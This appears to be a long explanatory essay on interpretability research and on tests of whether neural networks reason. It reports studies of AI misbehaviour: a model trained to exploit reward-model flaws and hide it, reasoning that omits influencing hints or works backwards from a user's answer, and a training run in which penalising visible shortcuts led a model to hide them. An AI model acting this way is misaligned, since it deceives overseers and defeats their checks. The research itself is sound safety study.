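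The pentagon from the last section packs five features into two numbers. Suppose those numbers are 0.31 and 0.95. Feature B at strength 1 reproduces them, and so do A and C together at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is 1 × λ for B and 3.24 × λ for A and C, so it leads the autoencoder to use B alone.

That is usually right, because features are rarely active together. But if A and C are both active at strength 1, the sparsest explanation is B alone at strength 0.62, so the autoencoder makes the same mistake as the small network. An autoencoder's results depend on the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

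*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently applied the same idea. Bricken and colleagues tried it on a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 hidden units. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their main autoencoder learned 4,096 features from 8 billion internal states, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew.

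One of the team then scored how well a description fitted each unit or feature, without knowing which it was. The median score was 0 for units, meaning that he could not even guess what they represented, and 12 for features, where a score above 8 meant fairly clear. The sample was only 162 units and features. In a larger automated test, Anthropic's Claude used a description of each feature or unit to predict which words it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units (guessing would give 50%). The features were easier to describe than the units, but by this measure the descriptions were far from complete.

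The team also ran a check much like the one Guided Backpropagation had failed. They shuffled the language model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. It found many features for single words, and the rest made little sense. The clearer features found in the original model therefore depended on what that model had learned.

To see how much of the layer the features covered, Bricken and colleagues replaced its output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This kept 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss. An autoencoder with 131,072 features kept 94.5%, but no particular number of features is a natural stopping point. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 features had three, including one for base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction nobody had expected to find.

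### Turning a feature up

Eight months later, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that people were using. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a word fragment, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's output. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features stayed inactive over 10 million word fragments, which left about 12 million in use.

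The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. To test whether the feature affected the model's answers, the team held it at ten times its highest normal value. In an exchange that Anthropic published, the model's answer to a question about its physical form included "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The company put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's advice to someone with $10 would be to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

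The demonstration shows that the feature influences what the model writes, but the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a level that never occurs in ordinary use. The feature's label is also inexact. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that researchers name features after the examples that activate them most strongly, although most of this feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that weaker activations fitted the labels less well. They also had trouble measuring whether a feature responds every time its subject comes up.

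A feature for programming errors is better evidence, because the team tried to prove its label wrong. It activated on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in programs written in three different languages. The same misspelling in an English sentence did not activate it, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It also activated on division by zero and other faults that involved no misspelling.

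*Scaling Monosemanticity* then reports the effects of changing the feature's strength. When the researchers turned it up, the model produced an error message for a correct program that added 1 and 2. When they pushed it far below zero, the model processed the misspelt program as if it had no mistake and gave the answer 3. After a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the program without the mistake. The last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt, but all three fit the label and are hard to explain if the feature merely happened to be active near errors.

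Finding every feature with this method is impractical. Anthropic estimated that it would take far more computing power than training the model did.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A list of features also doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, replacing the hidden units with 30 million features across all the layers. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, then kept only the important connections in a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

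For 36 + 59, the graph shows two routes working at the same time:

- **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The answer takes both routes. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and the other finds that it ends in 5, and the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the rough estimate only has to be within about 5 of the true sum.

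When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for its answer showed the two routes and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arose because the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while backpropagation shaped how it adds, and nothing made the description match the method.

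This is some of the clearest support for Brooks's complaint that networks don't know how they reach their answers, but it is also evidence against the older complaint that nobody else can find out.

The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

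In a simpler case, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

These results meet the test for refuting the charge of opacity, because the researchers identified an internal cause, altered it and correctly predicted the new output. They did this in a commercial language model far larger than the small networks that Jaakkola thought someone might understand.

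The researchers did this only for a limited set of cases, however. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases presented in the paper are successes. Even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute does not reproduce the original model exactly, and the researchers cannot interpret the difference. The method also does not explain why attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another, moves the information it does.

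Two medical examples show how much the results vary. In the first, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about, which was disturbed vision. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis it had represented. This is close to what Vedaldi's patient would want, a reason for one decision and evidence that the reason led to it.

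In the second example, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph linked the answer to heart disease but did not show whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another. Both were textbook cases, and the researchers warned against relying on the method without a medical expert.

Since May 2025, outsiders have been able to try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws these graphs for models with downloadable weights.

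### When a simple method did better

In the same month as the addition result, a team at Google DeepMind reported a setback. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the features were useful for a task that people cared about anyway. They chose detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful, and compared the features with a much simpler tool, a linear probe:

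score = w · x + b

The probe is a weighted sum of the same internal numbers x. Training sets the weights using prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe has no hidden layers, so it takes very little compute to train and run.

The researchers used Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. They trained each method on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources, to see whether it had learned something general. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's safety training, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text and asked the model to do something such as repeat it in capitals.

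| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of prompt |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not even fit the training prompts |
| About 20 features | Did well on prompts like the training ones, clearly worse on the new kinds |
| Features from an autoencoder given extra training on chats | Closed about half the gap to the probe |

Smith and colleagues had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to do better on new prompts than a probe that could use everything, because it should have had less chance to pick up accidental patterns. Instead it did worse. They then trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, and it also did worse on new prompts, apparently because the autoencoder had discarded information that the task needed.

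The features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in a bracket. The team removed these differences, which the probe might otherwise have used as a shortcut, so the comparison slightly favoured the probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor data.

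Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed the conclusion in a discussion of the DeepMind post. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse in this comparison, because nothing guarantees that a detector using few concepts will work better on new data. Another participant pointed out that people had chosen harmful intent as a category, and the model might divide it up differently. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had changed its view because of several failures together, and that if autoencoders were as good as people hoped, useful applications should not be so hard to find.

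Marks's objection is fair when applied to the single experiment, but other work has found faults in the autoencoders themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result undermines the common practice of judging autoencoders by how well they reconstruct data. We cannot tell from Templeton and colleagues' figure of at least 65%, for example, how many of Claude's own features they had found.

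Researchers can train a probe only if they know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. A probe would therefore have helped the pneumonia project only with dangers that the researchers had already thought of. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, and doesn't show that the model uses it.

### What should the field aim for?

The most hopeful forecast came a month after the DeepMind post, in Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He argued that researchers should work much harder on seeing inside these systems, and called the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. He also gave a scientific reason, similar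 to that of the CERN physicist Innocente. Networks now predict DNA and protein sequences well without giving people any insight into biology, and interpretability might recover what the networks have learned.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who had worked on ImageNet-A, and Laura Hiscott objected to attempts to explain a model from its smallest parts upwards. They doubted that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a model with terabytes of weights to a paragraph, because a model that could be summarised so briefly would not have needed to be so large. They pointed out that weather forecasters do not track every molecule, and that people often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next.

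Their second argument was that a short explanation keeps the general pattern but drops the exceptions, where a system is most likely to be dangerous. Third, they said that more than a decade of work had produced almost nothing. Besides saliency maps and autoencoders, they cited DeepMind's study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. After months, researchers had identified the parts involved in one task, but those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

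The argument about size is convincing against a complete account of a model, but many useful questions don't require one. Researchers can describe the two routes for addition in a few lines, and knowing them makes it possible to change a year in a citation predictably. The argument about exceptions is harder to answer. Researchers can draw an attribution graph for an unusual prompt as easily as for a common one, but they have to know which prompt to examine, and they will probably learn little from the graph three times out of four.

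Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommended representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many units without tracing circuits. Hendrycks had helped develop it, so he was comparing a rival method's record with the promise of his own. The two approaches are also closer than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, since a feature in an autoencoder is also a pattern across many units.

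Neel Nanda and the other DeepMind researchers took a position between these. They no longer expected autoencoders to uncover a complete set of a model's true concepts, and doubted that such a set exists. But they thought partial understanding could still help with practical questions, such as whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They kept autoencoders as one tool among several and turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. They also wanted each method tested against the best simple alternative, on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

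A model that Marks's team deliberately made flawed shows why that comparison matters. The team trained it to exploit known weaknesses in the networks that score answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those weaknesses that was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, but in only one without the chat formatting. After any poem, the model tended to add an unrequested verse about having written it. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

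The researchers knew about the hidden goal before they looked, so the result is less impressive as a discovery. Marks later wrote that in his own team's exercise, where people had to discover the goal, searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for interpretability. Outsiders would not have that option, because companies rarely publish their training data.

### Does written reasoning open the box?

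Reasoning models appear easier to interpret because they write out their steps before they answer. The model's explanation about carrying the 1 came after its answer, so it could not have influenced that answer. Written reasoning, by contrast, becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so it can affect the answer, but it may still leave out what influenced the answer most.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4, as if it had calculated forwards. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem,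 the model calculated the square root of 64 correctly whatever the user suggested.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this sort of omission happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the model's written reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

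Those rates are too low for silence to prove that a model ignored a hint. But they probably make written reasoning look worse than it is on longer tasks. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, whereas it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down intermediate results, which a reader can then check.

A developer might try to improve matters by penalising bad behaviour that appears in the reasoning, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways round the intended task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which on its own would have looked like success. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this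 as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

DeepSeek had also rewarded R1 for how it wrote its reasoning, but the reward was for keeping to one language, which gives a model much less incentive to hide anything. Under a penalty like Google's, a developer could not tell from the text alone whether a model had stopped taking shortcuts or stopped mentioning them. To find out, the developer would have to check the work itself or use a probe on the model's internal numbers, provided that nobody then trained the model to satisfy the probe.

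## What was the evidence that deep networks do not reason?

Critics argued that networks only match patterns long before there were reasoning models, which write out what looks like reasoning before they answer. Their evidence was a series of simple tests, published between 1998 and 2024, that networks failed. A failed test might show that one network cannot do a task, that a way of training networks does not teach it, or that no network could ever do it. Most of these tests support one of the first two conclusions, but writers who cited them sometimes drew the third.

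### Why a network answered 14 for 15

Marcus ran the oldest of these tests in 1997 and published it in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The input and output each had one unit per digit. The networks learned to copy the training numbers and some new even numbers, but they failed on every odd number, answering 14 for 15, for example.

The way training changes weights explains this error. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the correct value for the last output unit was 0 in every example. Whenever that unit gave a higher value, training pushed the value down, until the unit stayed off. The last input unit was also always 0. A weight that multiplies 0 has a gradient of zero, so the weights leading out of that unit kept their random starting values. Given 15 (1111), the network copied the first three digits and put 0 at the end,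 giving 14 (1110).

As with the pictures of stars and moons, more than one rule fits the training examples. One is to copy every digit, and another is to copy every digit except the last and put 0 at the end.

Adding hidden units or layers did not help, so the result covers a family of networks, but not all networks. If every digit shared the same weight and bias, as in a convolutional layer, the network would learn from the other digits that 1 becomes 1 and 0 becomes 0, and would apply this to the last digit. Marcus accepted that convolution solves a related problem, recognising an object wherever it appears in a picture, but objected that the solution is not general, because a designer has to know in advance which parts of a problem should share weights.

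### Breakout with the paddle moved

Marcus's favourite example of poor transfer came from *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017). They trained a network on 200,000 frames of the game Breakout using A3C, a DeepMind method that learns which moves earn points, then tested it on altered versions of the game without further training. Their own rival system learned cause-and-effect rules between objects, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and used them to plan its moves.

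With the paddle a few pixels higher, the A3C player averaged 0.6 points a game and the rival 41.4. With a wall in the middle of the screen, they averaged 9.6 and 35.2. The rival received a ready-made list of objects instead of a picture, so the team also gave this information to a version of the A3C player, which averaged 11.1 with the raised paddle and 8.0 with the wall.

These averages are less informative than they look. Kansky and colleagues give no score for the A3C player on the standard game, so we can't tell how much its score fell when the paddle was moved. Its scores also had a spread of about 20 points either side of the 0.6 average.

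Another of their tests is better evidence about cause and effect. The player lost a point for hitting a brick of either of two colours, and during training these bricks appeared in random places. In the test, they were all in one half of the screen. The A3C player showed no preference for the safe half, though the rival did. Varied practice had not taught it which colours to avoid, or at least not well enough to change where it aimed. The team had trained both players until they stopped improving, so a lack of practice does not explain the result. The result counts against one way of training game players, but the team did not try a different kind of deep network on this test.

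### One distracting sentence

In Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, the task was to answer a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. Jia and Liang built their distracting sentences from the questions:

1. Take a question, such as which ABC division handles domestic television distribution.
2. Change some of its words, here "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign".
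3. Invent an answer of the right type, such as "Central Park", and turn the result into a statement.
4. Have paid workers correct the grammar and reject any statement that really answers the original question.
5. Add the statement to the end of the passage.

Jia and Liang got the well-known fall from 75% to 36% by trying up to five versions of each statement and keeping the one that lowered the score most. They also tested a single version chosen at random, and gave the same passages to people. The scores below include partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

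| Passage | Average of sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With one statement chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With the most harmful statement | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The random statement is the fairer comparison, because five attempts also give people five chances to make an ordinary slip. It lowered the systems' scores by about 29 points and people's by 3.4, so most of the fall was specific to the systems. When the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely were misled, 96.6% of their wrong answers were taken from the added statement.

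These systems ignored changes that altered the meaning, such as "NBC" for "ABC". Adversarial images expose the opposite fault, in which a classifier reacts to a change that means nothing.

Jia and Liang retrained one system on passages with added statements, and its score on the attacked passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the statement at the beginning and used different false answers, it scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the reply that more data will fix such failures. Other researchers tried more varied data. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a version of the attack with more diverse statements, meant to stop systems learning superficial clues, and a new edition of the reading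 test that included questions with no answer.

### Combining known words in new ways

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks could do this. Their artificial language, SCAN, has 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" means jumping three times, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. They used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading method for machine translation.

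After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave a score of about 93%. Results were much worse when the test differed systematically from the training data. When networks were trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 or more, the best of the networks got 20.8% right. Its score rose to 60.2% when it was given the correct length of each answer, so some of its errors came from ending the answer at the wrong point.

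In the test closest to the "dax" example, the networks learned "jump" only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of command. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni wrote that the networks "fail spectacularly" at this sort of problem.

*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks tested on SCAN, like those trained on even numbers, had learned something true of their examples, in which "jump" never combined with another word. Its redesigned network did substantially better. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned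 the test itself, arguing that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks lack any ability to combine known parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2023) produced the best evidence against this claim in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a network on a constantly changing stream of small tasks that required this ability, so it practised the skill instead of one fixed set of words. James Devitt of New York University reported that the network did as well as people and sometimes better, and that both did better than ChatGPT and GPT-4.

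The 2017 failure was therefore real, but it came from how the networks were trained, not from a limit on all networks. A critic can fairly say that Lake and Baroni had to train a network specifically for this skill, and that the language models of 2023 had not fully acquired it from predicting text. Baroni said these models had improved but still struggled with it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

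A network can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that networks used three rules of thumb that usually work:

- **Same words:** the second sentence follows if all its words are in the first. This fails for "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".
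- **Unbroken stretch:** any run of words in the first sentence is true. This fails for "The man beside the dog slept" and "The dog slept".
- **Complete clause:** any clause inside the first sentence is true. This fails for "If the bus left, Anna walked" and "The bus left".

They built a test with many sentences on which these rules give the wrong answer. Networks trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs did very poorly on it, including BERT, a Google language model that was among the best of its time.

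In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao examined a test on which BERT had reached 77%. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible linking assumptions, and the system has to choose the assumption that makes the argument work. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, it still reached 71%. They concluded that misleading statistical cues in the wording could account for BERT's entire performance.

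Those two figures are the best of several training runs. The averages, 67.1% with the whole argument and 65.6% without it, are stronger evidence because the argument added only 1.5 points. But the score of a network trained without the argument shows only that the cues are enough to reach it, not that BERT used nothing else when it had the whole question. Similarly, a network's ability to identify the hospital from an X-ray did not prove that a pneumonia detector relied on that information.

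Evidence from other tests was more favourable to BERT. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT used relevant knowledge to answer common-sense questions, and that its accuracy was higher where more of that knowledge was present. This is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that BERT as a whole had learned only tricks. The 2019 studies are better evidence that particular tests rewarded networks for the wrong thing.

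### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, made a more theoretical charge. In 2018 he dismissed deep learning's achievements as "curve fitting", by which he meant finding a formula that passes close to the data. He argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that this leaves most questions about causes out of reach. He arranged such questions on a ladder with three rungs:

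- **Association:** how likely is y among cases where x happened? This is written P(y | x).
- **Intervention:** how likely would y be if someone made x happen? This is written P(y | do(x)).
- **Counterfactual:** given what did happen, what would have happened if x had been different?

To see why the rungs differ, suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with pneumonia and sends most of the severe cases to intensive care.

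| Patients | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 16 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All | 17 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

A network that learned only where patients were treated and whether they died would predict slightly more deaths in intensive care. That is a correct association. But intensive care halves the death rate in both groups, from 40% to 20% for severe cases and from 10% to 5% for mild ones. To answer the question about intervention, each group's rate has to count in proportion to the group's size:

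P(death | do(intensive care)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

The same sum for the ward gives 25%. These answers are right only if severity is the one thing that affected both where doctors sent patients and whether they died. The table cannot show whether that is true. Finding out requires an experiment or knowledge of how hospitals work.

It is even harder to say whether intensive care would have saved a woman who died on the ward. The same death rates could arise if intensive care saved half of the patients who would die on the ward and harmed nobody, or if it saved more than half and killed a few who would have lived.

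Pearl's argument about records like these is correct, but it applies to any learner that has only such records, whether a deep network, a person or a program that follows rules. A network that acts can also make its own interventions, as the Breakout player did whenever it moved the paddle, but that player's failures show that acting does not guarantee learning causes. Language models learn from text in which people report experiments and argue about causes, so curve fitting can give them correct answers to many questions about intervention. Only tests can show whether they can work out new answers.

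Some machine learning researchers accepted much of the criticism. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Bernhard Schölkopf called for humility about what the field could do. He recalled arguing with a colleague who wanted to use deep learning to separate the underlying factors that make data vary. Schölkopf thought this was already a question about causes.

### The kiwi problem

The most widely discussed of these experiments came from Apple in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that many models had probably met in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made longer versions, and versions with a remark that should make no difference, such as this one:

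Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. How many does he have?

The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the five small kiwis count toward the total. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted them and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

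| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The falls in the second column are weak support for this. If a model gets 88% of such problems right in the long run, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2, so it could easily score from 82 to 94 by chance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made this objection in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. In their analysis, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did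 significantly better, and the rest showed no significant difference. They did find weak evidence of a fall across the models as a group.

The new versions may also have been harder. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template used totals between 100 and 500. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers were larger overall. They retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between problems, and found a significant change in eight. In four of those, the effect disappeared when they accounted for the size of the numbers. One small model, Phi-2, had no significant trouble with the new versions when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had understood the problems but calculated badly. For two others, they found no better explanation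 than patterns learned from the training data.

Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

They also suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning. To test this, they trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, and it became no better at problems with two. This shows that one small model did not benefit from one kind of extra training. But two extra clauses did not lower the score of o1-preview, which is also a deep network, and that is evidence against any wider conclusion.

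The irrelevant remarks are much stronger evidence. Ivanova's team found that all 25 models did significantly worse when problems included them, and scores fell too far for chance or difficult sums to explain. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark did not generally help. In another problem, a customer buys school supplies at stated prices, and the text adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct bill is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90.

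*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) reran the test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and offers a more charitable explanation. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones in the same style. Scores fell by almost the same amount as on Apple's. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem whose remark a reasonable person might think relevant, such as a second price for the same item. On the 117 problems that remained, scores fell by two points at most, too little to distinguish from no fall. On this explanation, the models had treated whatever the questioner mentioned as meant to be used.

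The rerun shows that current models can ignore a clearly irrelevant remark. But so could GPT-4o, which Apple had also tested, so the difference comes more from the choice of problems than from two years of progress. The filter also discarded 88% of the problems, and a model's judgement of what is irrelevant may favour remarks that models handle well. It is hard to argue that last year's prices are relevant to today's bill, but the small kiwis are more debatable, since some people might suppose that Oliver threw them away. Giving the same problems to schoolchildren would show how often people make that assumption, but neither Apple's study nor the rerun included human participants.

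## Does the charge of shallowness survive reasoning models and AI-made proofs?

Most of the networks that failed on "jump twice" or subtracted the small kiwis had learned mainly by imitating examples. Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) forecast how far that kind of learning could go. It responded to OpenAI researchers who had found that language models kept getting better at predicting text as they trained on more data. Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the trend might not last, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits".

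### What the wall was

Marcus's evidence included anecdotes and contest results. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a program built from hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. Marcus concluded that networks needed to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols, partly because networks struggled even with arithmetic and because symbols lend themselves to formal verification, in which a computer proves that a design is correct.

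The essay set no date or test for its claims, so people have judged them differently. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later models no longer had most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but not that the underlying problem had gone away. In *Math is hard* (2023), he cited a network with 2 billion weights that still got many multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records.

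By early 2025 Marcus was claiming vindication. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he argued that making models larger had stopped producing large all-round gains, and that companies had therefore needed a new technique, letting models reason longer before answering. He conceded that the essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* objects that reasoning models are still language models with extra reinforcement learning (training by reward).

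Both descriptions are accurate. Marcus was right that companies would need more than just larger and larger text predictors. But his title was "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and o1 and R1 are deep networks too, so at most one way of training such networks had hit a wall.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 several of the Apple researchers behind the kiwi problem tested reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) first examined whether standard mathematics tests could show that these models reason. On one popular test, an ordinary model did about as well as a reasoning model if it could make several attempts using the same total amount of text. The reasoning model had a clearer advantage on the 2024 AIME exam and a larger one on the 2025 exam. Models scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although people had scored higher, which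 suggests that some of the older questions had been in the training data.

The team therefore switched to four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent while their own is absent.
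- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible.

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 discs onto the largest. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

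Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its written reasoning switched on and DeepSeek's R1, with versions that answered directly. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 word fragments per attempt. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles while writing less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

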